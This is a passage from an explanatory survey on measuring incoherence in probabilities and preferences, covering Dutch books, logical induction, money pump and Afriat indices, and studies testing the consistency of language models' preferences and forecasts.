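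The method assumes that we have described the logical relations between the questions correctly. To get a reliable bound from a sample, the inputs must also be independent draws from the same source, and the bettor must fix the stakes for each input before seeing its answers. We can't tell from a positive bound which question the predictor got wrong, and a predictor with a bound of zero may still be poorly calibrated, because coherent answers can have nothing to do with the truth.

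The exact bound can also be unstable. For a predictor that gives only the top two pairs of answers, the bound is zero. If the two answers of 0.5 become 0.499 and 0.501, it jumps to just over 0.25, because the bettor can now tell the two kinds of input apart. Limiting how quickly the stakes can change with the answer prevents such jumps, but also lowers the bound in some cases.

In tests of four AI classifiers on two collections of texts, all seven planned bounds were positive, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. They were between about half and nine tenths of the calibration errors estimated from the true labels. Varying the stakes with the answers improved the bounds only slightly over constant stakes, so for these classifiers most of the detectable error was visible in the average answers.

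## How does limited computation change exploitability?

The theorems linking incoherence to sure loss assume a bettor who can find the best Dutch book, however much calculation that takes. An agent needs to do much the same calculation to repair its credences. With more than a few dozen propositions, the calculation may be infeasible for both the bettor and the agent.

### Why coherence is hard to check

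The linear program for the best Dutch book has a constraint for every possible world. Twenty independent propositions allow 2²⁰ worlds, or about a million, and fifty allow about 10¹⁵. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts, each day's return falls into one of four ranges, so there are 256 outcomes over four days and more than a trillion over twenty.

A cleverer method could avoid listing the worlds, but probably not in every case. Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether credences are coherent probabilistic satisfiability, and Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete. Whenever credences are coherent, then, there is a short proof that they are. For credences in n propositions, the proof is a probability distribution over at most n + 1 worlds that agrees with them. Anyone given that distribution can check it in polynomial time, meaning that the number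 of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Testing whether an agent's credences are coherent is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. One such problem is satisfiability, the problem of whether a list of conditions can all be true together. An agent with credence 1 in every condition on the list is coherent exactly when they can, so a fast test for coherence would also settle satisfiability. As *Phase Transitions of the Typical Algorithmic Complexity of the Random Satisfiability Problem* (2017) explains, a fast algorithm for satisfiability would solve every problem of this kind quickly, and most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

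NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Most satisfiability problems that arise in practice are easy, according to *Phase Transition and Network Structure in Realistic SAT Problems* (2013). *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) describes a similar pattern for the probabilistic version. Random problems with few or many constraints are quick to solve, but solving times rise sharply near the point where about half the problems have a solution. More realistic satisfiability problems also have a hard region, though in a different place. So a computer may well be able to check someone's credences in a hundred everyday propositions for coherence, even though no known method is fast for every such set.

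The bettor's computation is limited too, and a bettor can't exploit incoherence it can't find. But the bettor may be able to choose a problem that is hard for the agent and whose answer the bettor already knows. Suppose a bettor multiplies two large primes, shows the agent the product, and offers bets on the binary digits of the smaller prime. The product determines every digit, so a credence of 0.5 in any of them is incoherent. The bettor knows the digits and is certain to win, while the agent would have to factor the product to avoid losing.

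### Bettors who combine only a few propositions

A simple way to model a limited bettor is to let each book involve at most k propositions. Dragonevskiy's "ladder theorem" of September 2026 gives the agent's exploitability by such a bettor, per unit of total stake:

Eₖ = the largest value, over all sets of k propositions, of the largest-gap distance from coherence within that set.

The proof applies De Bona and Finger's theorem to each set separately. If all the bets are on propositions in one set, the payoffs depend only on which of those propositions are true, so the most the bettor can win is the distance from coherence within the set. The bettor then picks the set with the largest distance. Allowing more propositions can only help the bettor, so Eₖ never falls as k rises, and it equals the agent's full exploitability once k covers every proposition.

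For a fixed k, the computation is manageable. A hundred propositions contain 161,700 sets of three, each with at most eight combinations of truth values. The geometry comes from older work on local relaxations, which replace the set of coherent assignments with a larger set in which only small groups of credences must be coherent. Dragonevskiy's contribution is to match each relaxation to a class of bettors.

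The count assumes we know which combinations of truth values are possible within each small set. This is easy to determine for the sets Dragonevskiy considers, which fit known rules of inference. But a single proposition can be a long formula that is a contradiction without obviously being one, so determining which truth values are possible can be hard even when k = 1.

Credences can be coherent on every small set of propositions and still be incoherent overall. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in each of A, B and C, and 0 in each of "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C". The credences involving any two of the three are coherent, since exactly one of the two might be true. But if no two can be true together, the credences in A, B and C should add up to at most 1, and they add up to 1.5.

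A bettor can exploit this by selling the agent a $1 bet on each of A, B and C for $1.50 in total, and buying from the agent a $1 bet on each conjunction for nothing.

| How many of A, B and C are true | Agent collects ($) | Agent pays out on conjunctions ($) | Net receipts ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The agent gets back at most $1 of its $1.50, so it loses at least 50 cents on a total stake of $6, or 1/12 per unit of stake. No book can guarantee a larger loss per unit of stake, because credences of 5/12 in each of A, B and C and 1/12 in each conjunction are coherent and differ from the agent's by exactly 1/12.

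The bettor needs all six propositions to guarantee a profit. Without "B and C", the remaining credences are coherent because they fit a 50% chance that only A is true and a 50% chance that only B and C are true. Without A, they fit a 50% chance that only B is true and a 50% chance that only C is true. By symmetry, the credences in any five of the propositions are coherent, so the agent's exploitability is zero up to k = 5 and 1/12 at k = 6.

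Conflicts can involve any number of propositions. Suppose an agent has credence 0 in each ticket winning the lottery with 1,000 tickets. Any 999 of these credences are coherent, since the remaining ticket might win. A bettor who can use all 1,000 can buy a $1 bet on each ticket for nothing and be sure of collecting $1, but a bettor limited to 999 tickets can't be sure of winning.

### How small violations add up

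Conflicts spread over many propositions also arise in long arguments. Suppose an agent reasons in ten steps, each combining the previous conclusion with one new premise. It has credence 0.98 in its starting claim and 0.99 in every new premise. The agent's doubt about a claim is 1 minus its credence in that claim. If a conclusion follows from two claims, a coherent agent's doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of its doubts about the two claims. The agent's credence in the first conclusion should therefore be at least 0.97, but it is 0.962, which is 0.008 too low.

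If the agent falls short by 0.008 at every step, its credence in the final conclusion is 0.80. Without the shortfalls, it would be at least 0.88. In general, if each of n steps adds at most m premises, the doubt about each premise is at most ε, and no step falls short by more than δ, then

final doubt ≤ starting doubt + n(mε + δ).

Here the limit is 0.02 + 10 × (0.01 + 0.008) = 0.20, which the agent just reaches. The limit rises by 0.018 with each step, so for this agent it passes 1 at the 55th step and is uninformative from then on. Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams proved versions without δ in the 1960s and 1970s, and Dragonevskiy added the allowance for small violations.

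A bettor can exploit the first step by selling the agent $1 bets on the two premises for a total of $1.97 and buying one on the conclusion for 96.2 cents. The agent pays a net $1.008 and gets back at most $1. If the bettor does the same at every step, the bets on intermediate conclusions cancel, because the bettor buys each at one step and sells it at the next. This leaves eleven bets on premises and one on the final conclusion. The agent loses 8 cents on a total stake of $12, or about 0.67 cents per dollar, compared with 0.27 cents per dollar for a single step.

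For an argument of j steps, this book earns 0.8 × j/(j + 2) cents per dollar staked. With $1 on each bet, the total sure loss grows in proportion to j, but the loss per dollar staked always stays below 0.8 cents.

Dragonevskiy adds that too much confidence in a conclusion can also be exploited, but this is true only if the agent's other credences set an upper limit on that confidence. A conclusion can be true even when the premises are false, so being more confident in the conclusion than in the premises isn't incoherent in itself.

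### Logical induction

The bettors so far choose a book once, from a fixed list of propositions. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) consider an agent that reasons indefinitely. Every day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for a share in each sentence of a mathematical language, while a slow deductive process proves more and more theorems. A share in a sentence is a $1 bet on it.

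The bettors, called traders, are programs that place orders each day based on prices up to and including that day's. A trader must compute its strategy in time polynomial in the day number, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so no price would stop the trading.

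Many sentences are never proved or disproved, so the value of a trader's shares may never be settled. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the shares in every world consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the prices if these values, taken over all days and worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits them.

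For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents every day from then on. The criterion rules out such prices.

The logical induction criterion rules out permanent incoherence. If A and B provably exclude each other, but the price of "A or B" settles one cent away from the sum of their prices, a trader can keep making about a cent a day without risk. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that under this criterion the price of every sentence converges, and that the limiting prices are coherent.

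Prices also become accurate before proofs are found. If a program can quickly list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are extremely long. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that an agent could price "my opponent will cooperate" in this way while still looking for a proof.

### Why there is no useful limit at a given date

The criterion allows any finite loss, so a trader could win a billion dollars from the agent before the prices improve. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, however, limits how much each trader can gain. It lists all the polynomial-time traders and combines them into one, giving the kth trader with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^−(k+b). It then sets prices so that the combination can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, and therefore less than $1 in total. The other traders' weighted losses can't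 exceed $2, so the kth trader can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

With a $1 budget, the limit on losses is $12 for the first trader on the list and about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth. These limits hold at every date, but they are useful only for the first few traders.

In the online discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a critic points out that the algorithm has considered only finitely many traders by any given day. If it stopped adding traders after that day, the guarantee would fail, but every price so far would be the same. A defender replies that a learner always takes longer to notice complex patterns, and that a related forecasting method limits the total size of the mistakes but not when they happen. The critic seems right about the criterion, which by itself doesn't constrain prices over any finite period. The defender's point is a good reason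 to study particular algorithms, especially ones that list simple traders first.

No algorithm can compute, for every sentence and margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if it were a theorem. With such an algorithm, we could find out whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to something below $1, so for a small enough margin we eventually see a price that no theorem could have by that day. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems in a language rich enough to describe computer programs. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) accordingly lists better estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs as a way to improve the theory.

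The choice of polynomial time is fairly arbitrary. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, if we skip ahead quickly enough through the days of a polynomial-time inductor, we get prices that even exponential-time traders can't exploit.

### From prices to choices

Logical induction sets prices but doesn't specify how an agent should act. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a similar standard for an agent that faces a sequence of decisions. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. A hypothesis is a rule that gives a recommended option and a promised reward for each round.

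The standard requires that, in the long run, the agent's estimates not exceed its rewards on average. It also requires that if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between the predicted rewards and the actual rewards in those tests keeps growing.

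Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a known payment and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of pi is 1. A hypothesis that always recommends the known payment delivers what it promises, so the agent must eventually expect at least that much. If the agent's resources are too limited to predict the digits, a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises just under 0.5 delivers slightly more than that on average, so the agent must also eventually expect at least about 0.5. To earn what it expects, the agent must take the payment in nearly every round when it is above 0.5, and the bet in nearly every round when it is below.

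Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option is always guaranteed to pay at least a certain amount, and the agent can identify it efficiently, the agent's average reward is eventually at least the average guarantee. They interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. But this guarantee allows larger losses than logical induction does. An agent could miss out on a guaranteed dollar in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It would lose $1,000 in the first million rounds, and its total loss would grow without limit, but its average loss per round would approach zero.

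The algorithm holds an auction in each round, where hypotheses bid for the right to choose. A hypothesis can't bid more than the reward it promises or more than its current wealth. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, and every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. In one suggested schedule, hypothesis i receives 1/(t × i²) in round t. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the allowances paid out, so under this schedule it is at most about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds, or an average of 0.012 per round.

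This bound holds at a definite time, but it doesn't ensure that the agent chooses well by then. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends an option that always gives a reward of 0.5, and only the tenth recommends one that always gives 0.6. The tenth must accumulate more than 0.5 from its allowance before it can win an auction, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. Larger allowances would shorten the wait but let the agent overestimate its rewards by more in the meantime.

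The agent also needs more computing power than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if an agent meets the standard for every hypothesis that runs within a certain time limit, it can't itself run within that limit, as long as it keeps facing real choices and doesn't always expect the maximum reward. Their algorithm needs only slightly more time than the limit.

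## How is incoherence in preferences measured?

An agent with coherent credences can still lose money for certain if its preferences conflict. Gustafsson (2022) gives the standard example of someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, they will swap it for C, swap C for B, and then pay a small fee to get A back. They end up with what they started with, minus the fee. A series of trades like this is called a money pump, and it is the preference counterpart of a Dutch book.

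### The size of the fee

If the person will pay a fee of f for every swap, each turn around the cycle costs them 3f. Someone who would pay at most a tenth of a cent loses 0.3 cents per turn, while someone who would pay $10 loses $30. Both have the same cycle, but a trader would have to take the first person around it 10,000 times to make them lose as much as the second loses in one turn.

The fees needn't be equal. Suppose the person will pay 1 cent to go from A to C, 2 cents from C to B, and 6 cents from B to A. A full cycle costs 9 cents, an average of 3 cents per swap. The payments are also within 3 cents of being consistent. If A is worth 3 cents, C is worth 1 cent and B is worth nothing, the person overpays by exactly 3 cents on each swap.

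Suppose we can give every option a fixed value so that the agent never overpays for a swap by more than ε. The gains and losses in value cancel around any cycle, so the agent loses at most ε per swap on average. Conversely, if the set of options is finite and no cycle costs more than ε per swap on average, such values exist. Nearly consistent preferences therefore limit the average loss per trade, although, as with bets, small losses can still add up over a lifetime.

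Some philosophers doubt that a sensible agent with cyclic preferences would fall for the pump, because someone who foresees the last trade might refuse the first. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that foresight blocks the standard pump but describes other versions that work on agents who look ahead. The measures below set this dispute aside and put a monetary value on the conflict in the agent's choices.

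### Reading preferences from purchases

Shoppers rarely announce what they would pay to swap one thing for another, so economists infer preferences from purchases at known prices. Suppose a shopper makes these two trips:

| Price of an apple and a loaf | Shopper buys | Cost | Cost of the other trip's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2, $1 | 4 apples, 1 loaf | $9 | $6 |
| $1, $2 | 1 apple, 4 loaves | $9 | $6 |

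On the first trip, the shopper could have bought the second bundle and $3 of extra food. If more food is always better, they must prefer the first bundle. By the same reasoning, the second trip shows they prefer the second bundle, so no utility function fits both trips.

A purchase shows that the shopper likes the chosen bundle at least as much as any other bundle that cost the same, and more than any that cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids cycles of these comparisons that include at least one strict preference. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits some utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP.

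The theorem comes with a test. We look for a utility number uₜ for each purchase t, and a positive number λₜ for how much an extra dollar was worth at the time, such that for every pair of purchases

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at the prices of purchase t − cost of bundle t at those prices).

For the two shopping trips, this requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

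### Five ways to grade the conflict

GARP, like the Dutch book theorem, only sorts agents into two groups. Economists have proposed many grades, including these five:

- **Afriat's efficiency index** shrinks the shopper's budgets when we compare bundles. A purchase then counts as a preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e that leaves no violation.
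- **Varian's index** allows a different fraction for each purchase and takes the highest possible average.
- **The Houtman–Maks index** is the largest share of the purchases that fits some utility function.
- **The money pump index** is the profit a trader could make from a cycle, divided by what the shopper spent on the purchases in it.
- **Dean and Martin's minimum cost index** is the cheapest way to break every cycle by ignoring comparisons. Ignoring one costs the amount by which the rejected bundle was cheaper, and the index divides the total cost by total spending.

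Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, introduced the fourth of these. A trader who knew about both trips could buy 4 apples and a loaf at the second trip's prices for $6 and sell them to the shopper at the first trip's prices for $9. The trader could do the reverse with the other bundle, making $6 in total from someone who spends $18. In symbols, if the shopper buys bundle xₖ at prices pₖ, the index for a cycle is

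the sum of pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁), divided by the sum of pₖ·xₖ,

where the bundle after the last one is the first.

| Measure | Value for a consistent shopper | Value for the two trips |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat | 1 | 6/9 = 2/3 |
| Varian | 1 | (1 + 2/3)/2 = 5/6 |
| Houtman–Maks | 1 | 1/2 |
| Money pump | 0 | 6/18 = 1/3 |
| Minimum cost | 0 | 3/18 = 1/6 |

Varian's index and the minimum cost index are milder here because undoing one of the two comparisons is enough to break the cycle. The Houtman–Maks index would still be 1/2 if the rejected bundles had been only a cent cheaper.

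Echenique and colleagues show that the same purchases can be highly inconsistent by the money pump index and perfectly consistent by Afriat's index. In a simplified version of their example, a shopper pays $10 for bundle X when Y also costs $10, and later pays $100 for Y when X costs $2. A trader exploiting these choices would make $98 from the shopper's $110 of spending, so the money pump index is 89 percent. But Afriat's index is 1, the score of a perfectly consistent shopper, because shrinking the first budget by any amount breaks the cycle.

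The money pump index also has a fault in this example, because a small change in price can make it jump. If Y had cost $10.01 on the first occasion, there would have been no violation, and the index would have been 0 instead of 89 percent. Andrews therefore prefers Afriat's index, which has no such jumps, as a training penalty. He proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids the problem with exact ties, provided the model always spends its whole budget and makes each choice without regard to the others.

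Economists often describe 1 minus Afriat's index as the share of income that a consumer wastes. Echenique (2021) finds this reading questionable and shows that one person can score as more rational than another despite having less stable preferences. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend a more careful version. If the index is 2/3, the consumer's choices fit some utility function under which they could have saved at most a third on each purchase without being less satisfied. This seems a fair reading of the index, but it doesn't measure how much a trader could take from the consumer.

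### Expenditure and escrow

The money pump index divides a sure loss by expenditure, whereas the rate of loss for bets divides it by escrow. Expenditure and escrow are equal when an agent only buys bets, but an agent who only sells bets has an escrow and spends nothing.

Escrow wouldn't work for a money pump. The shopper's trades involve no uncertainty, so the most the shopper can lose by overpaying is exactly what they do lose, and the rate would be 1 for every cycle. An agent with a tiny credence in a contradiction would also get a rate of 1. Dividing the loss by expenditure instead gives small mistakes a small score, as dividing by the stake does in the neutral measures.

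The drawback is that expenditure includes money unrelated to the mistake. Suppose the shopper also buys a $9 chicken on each trip. The trader still makes $6, but the money pump index drops from 1/3 to 1/6, and Afriat's index rises from 2/3 to 5/6. A percentage from a study of groceries therefore isn't comparable with one from a study of whole household budgets.

### Households at the supermarket

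Echenique and colleagues applied their index to checkout records from four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. The records covered 494 households, and the economists grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods. Of the 494 households, 396 violated GARP at least once, and all but one of those had a violation involving just two periods.

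The violations were mostly mild. The average money pump index was about 6 percent, or $12.80 on an average month's food spending of $213. Even this overstates how exploitable the households were, because the 6 percent applies only to the periods in the cycle. A 6 percent pump on two average periods yields about $26, less than half a percent of the roughly $5,500 that such a household spent over the two years. The median household with a violation had three violations, counting cycles of up to four periods.

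With 26 periods there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so the economists used only cycles of up to length four. In a comment on the paper, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) proved that the mean and median index over all of a household's cycles are computationally hard to calculate, while the maximum and minimum are easy. For the rival indices, *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, gives a fast exact method for computing Afriat's index but proves that Varian's and the Houtman–Maks index are hard to compute.

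Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, avoids the problem by sampling. His method puts the purchases in a random order, checks a manageable set of cycles generated by that order, and corrects for short cycles turning up more often. For the 396 households, the estimated mean index was 6.07 percent, against 6.10 percent from short cycles alone, so the original shortcut barely changed the estimate. Each household's worst cycle had an index of 9.4 percent on average, and the highest was 40 percent.

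The mean is an odd measure of exploitability because it can fall when a trader gains opportunities. In Kader's example, a consumer makes three purchases that form three cycles, with indices of 25, 12.5 and 20 percent and a mean of 19.2 percent. Without the third purchase, only the first cycle would remain and the mean would be 25 percent. The maximum avoids this problem and seems a better guide to what a trader with limited funds could earn.

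One could also measure everything a trader could take, as *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) does by letting the trader exploit more than violations of GARP. But some of that profit comes from people whose preferences don't conflict. Suppose someone buys three jars of coffee at $2 each in a good month and one jar at $1 in a month when that is all they can spend. A trader who bought three jars in the cheap month and one in the expensive month would pay $5 and could sell them to this person for $7. The person just had more money in one month than in the other. The trader's total profit measures irrationality only if we assume that a dollar is always worth the same to the person.

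### When is a violation large?

We need something to compare an index of 6 percent with before we can call it small. Echenique and colleagues asked whether errors in the recorded prices could explain it. The stores' records gave shelf prices, and some shoppers had paid less by using coupons. They took the spread of coupon discounts, about 1.1 cents per unit, as the size of a typical error. With errors of that size, none of the violations was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. About 5 percent of the violations became significant only when they assumed an error one fifth as large.

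This is weaker evidence that households are rational than it may appear. The test is deliberately conservative, so it would often fail to reject consistency even if households were inconsistent. It also assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in every period.

Comparing the households with random shoppers doesn't help much either, because the random shoppers look more rational than the real ones. When the economists simulated households that divided the real households' budgets at random among the available products, only three or four of the 494 violated GARP, far fewer than in the real data.

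The number of products explains this. Suppose half the prices in a store double between two periods and the rest halve, and a shopper spreads spending evenly over every product in both periods. Each period's basket would have cost 25 percent more at the other period's prices, so neither basket was affordable when the shopper bought the other, and no cycle can arise. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves a general version, in which the chance that random spending violates GARP becomes exponentially small as the number of goods grows. Real households probably fail more often because they buy a few brands and switch between them.

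A good score therefore means little unless the choices could easily have produced a bad one. The indices also lack a clear link to statistical error. The economist Dembo shows that the Afriat, Varian and Houtman–Maks indices all fail basic robustness and consistency requirements for statistical measures.

### How far from expected utility?

GARP tests only whether a person has some utility function over bundles. Expected utility theory also requires a person choosing under risk to weight the utility of each payoff by its probability. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021), by Echenique, Imai and Saito, measures how far a person's choices depart from the theory, assuming the person doesn't seek out risk. The measure is how much the person's beliefs would have to vary from one choice to the next for the choices to fit the theory.

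Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $1 if it lands tails. Heads tickets cost 60 cents and tails tickets cost 40 cents, yet someone buys 51 heads tickets and 49 tails tickets. Because the odds are even, a person who maximizes expected utility and doesn't like risk would never buy more of the expensive ticket than the cheap one. The purchase is consistent with maximizing expected utility only if the person acts as though the odds of heads were at least 3 to 2. The smallest factor by which the odds must change is therefore 1.5, and the measure of incoherence is that factor minus 1, or 0.5.

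We could keep the beliefs fixed and suppose that the person misread the relative prices by a factor of 1.5, or that a dollar was worth 1.5 times as much to them after heads. Echenique, Imai and Saito prove that all three adjustments always give the same answer.

The answer is very different from a money pump index. Suppose a person buys 51 of the more expensive ticket and 49 of the cheaper one, then does the same after the prices swap. The table compares this person with one who buys 90 and 10 each time.

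| Tickets bought, dearer and cheaper | Factor by which the odds must change | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|
| 51, 49 | 1.5 | 0.8% |
| 90, 10 | 1.5 | 28% |

The factor depends only on which ticket the person buys more of, so it can be the same for a trivial mistake and an expensive one. A person may be far from expected utility by this measure and still lose less than 1 percent of their spending to a trader. Andrews proposes an index that depends on the amounts. One payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being shrunk to a fraction E of its size, and the index is the largest E at which the choices fit expected utility for some probabilities. The index is 49/51, or about 0.96, for the first person and 10/90, or about 0.11, for the second.

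### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Language models have scored very well on simple budget problems. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. Its average score on Afriat's index was above 0.997 for each type of decision, higher than people scored in similar experiments. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) ran 100 simulations of 25 decisions on four models and found that its GPT and DeepSeek models outscored people. All four models did significantly better than random choice, so the test could distinguish their choices from random ones. But choosing between two goods is an easy case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also warns that results depend on the prompt, the model version and the subject of the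 decision.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They fitted a utility model that gives each outcome a bell-shaped range of values. It predicts the chance of choosing one outcome over another from how much their ranges overlap.

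The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a cycle, compared with a quarter for random answers. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

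These are strong results for consistency within one kind of question. But combining both orders of the options makes a model that always picks the first one look indifferent between everything. And a rate of cycles, like the Houtman–Maks index, doesn't measure how much a model would pay at each step.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made the test harder by varying the outcomes. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After checking the ladders, they kept 100 and compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A consistent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same statement.

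Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 percent of the seven-step sequences never went down, with a range from 10.1 to 80.1 percent. Yet when asked to compare two versions directly, the models chose the better one 97 percent of the time. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. Reasoning before answering raised the score of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, in the smallest from 25.3 to 58.2 percent, but lowered the score of GLM-4.5 from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

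This is good evidence against treating the models' preferences as fully coherent, but weaker evidence of how incoherent they are. One changed answer in 20 moves a rate by five percentage points, which can make a whole sequence fail. Curves that only rise or only fall fitted the rates closely, with an average R² of 0.93, so many of the reversals must have been small. The two studies are compatible if large models have roughly ordered preferences with many local conflicts.

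Other tests give mixed results. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found that ten Llama models generally had transitive preferences, and that only the versions trained for chat or instructions violated transitivity. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each made choices in 12 sets of moral dilemmas. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets of choices, including 10 of the 12 from the best model, GPT-5.2. But the models followed a ranking decisively, choosing the same way at least nine times in ten, in only 8 of the 60. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models against the four axioms behind expected utility, and Andrews summarizes its findings as widespread violations that diminish when models reason more.

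A model may not act on its stated preferences, even if they are consistent. Zhou (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models their high-ranked outcomes as rewards for good work. In every task and for every model, the work was no better than with a low-ranked reward or no reward. Preferences may also vary with context. Although Mazeika and colleagues' results survived translation and rewording, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the setting in which people use a model reshapes its preferences. If so, a trader could profit by buying from a model in one setting and selling to it in another, even if its preferences were perfectly consistent within each.

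Andrews recommends giving a model one fixed role for each batch of questions, since he doubts that its answers in different roles should agree. Within a role, he would word the same problem in several ways and count any disagreement between the answers as a violation. He proposes generating many such problems automatically and using the sure loss, Afriat's index or his index for expected utility to evaluate models, or to penalize them during training. He reports no measurements, and he found no earlier study that had run the full test for subjective expected utility on a language model's choices. He points out that a model that passed every test could still have terrible goals, because the axioms require only that its choices fit some beliefs and some utility function.

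## How incoherent are people and language models?

Psychologists have known for decades that people's credences are incoherent. In the conjunction effect, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983, people judge two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the unpacking effect, the subject of a 1994 theory by Tversky and Derek Koehler, people give an event a higher probability when the question lists the ways it could happen. Forecasting researchers have tried to use such errors by correcting people's estimates or trusting coherent people more.

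### Adjusting and weighting human forecasts

In 2006 Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed replacing a person's estimates with the nearest coherent ones by Euclidean distance. Suppose someone gives probability 0.9 to Neil Armstrong having been the first man on the moon, 0.2 to Buzz Aldrin, and 0.8 to "Armstrong or Aldrin". The first two add up to 0.3 more than the third. The nearest coherent estimates are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, at a distance of about 0.17. This adjustment improves the total Brier score whoever was first.

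When researchers combine many people's forecasts, they can also use the distance as a weight, giving more influence to people whose estimates needed less adjustment. No theorem guarantees that this helps, but it has worked in several experiments, which Collins, Mandel and colleagues review in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) introduced the method, which improved group forecasts about sports and the economy. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues applied it to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from some 16,000 people. The weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate than forecasts that used the adjustment alone.

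Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, tested 58 psychology students on 60 general-knowledge topics. On each topic the students rated four statements, such as "Armstrong was first", "Armstrong was not first", "Aldrin was first" and "Armstrong or Aldrin was first". The best coherence weights came from checking whether the credences in Armstrong and Aldrin added up to the credence in "Armstrong or Aldrin". This is probably because a student who knows nothing can answer 0.5 to a claim and to its negation and look perfectly coherent, whereas answering 0.5 to all three statements in the Armstrong-or-Aldrin check is incoherent.

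Collins and colleagues found that weighting people by coherence sometimes reduced accuracy when the weights were most extreme. One of the rules they compared gives the most coherent person a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 1/2, and researchers can raise these weights to a power. With a power of 10, the second person counts for less than a thousandth as much as the first, so the group forecast is close to one person's opinion and loses the benefit of averaging many people's errors. Weighting also helped less when the task made coherence trivial. A person's coherence on one task was a poor predictor of their accuracy on another, so coherence seems to be a sign of knowing the subject more than of a general talent for forecasting.

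### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar ran the betting test that Andrews had proposed on language models. They chose 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date in late 2025, and gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at minus one, zero and plus one standard deviation. These ranges and their combinations give 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked for the probability of each event in a separate session, then computed the largest sure profit per unit of total stake, which is also the largest-gap distance from coherence. In the earlier example, where a model gave two neighboring ranges a total probability of 0.7833 but gave their combination 0.8167, this profit was 0.011.

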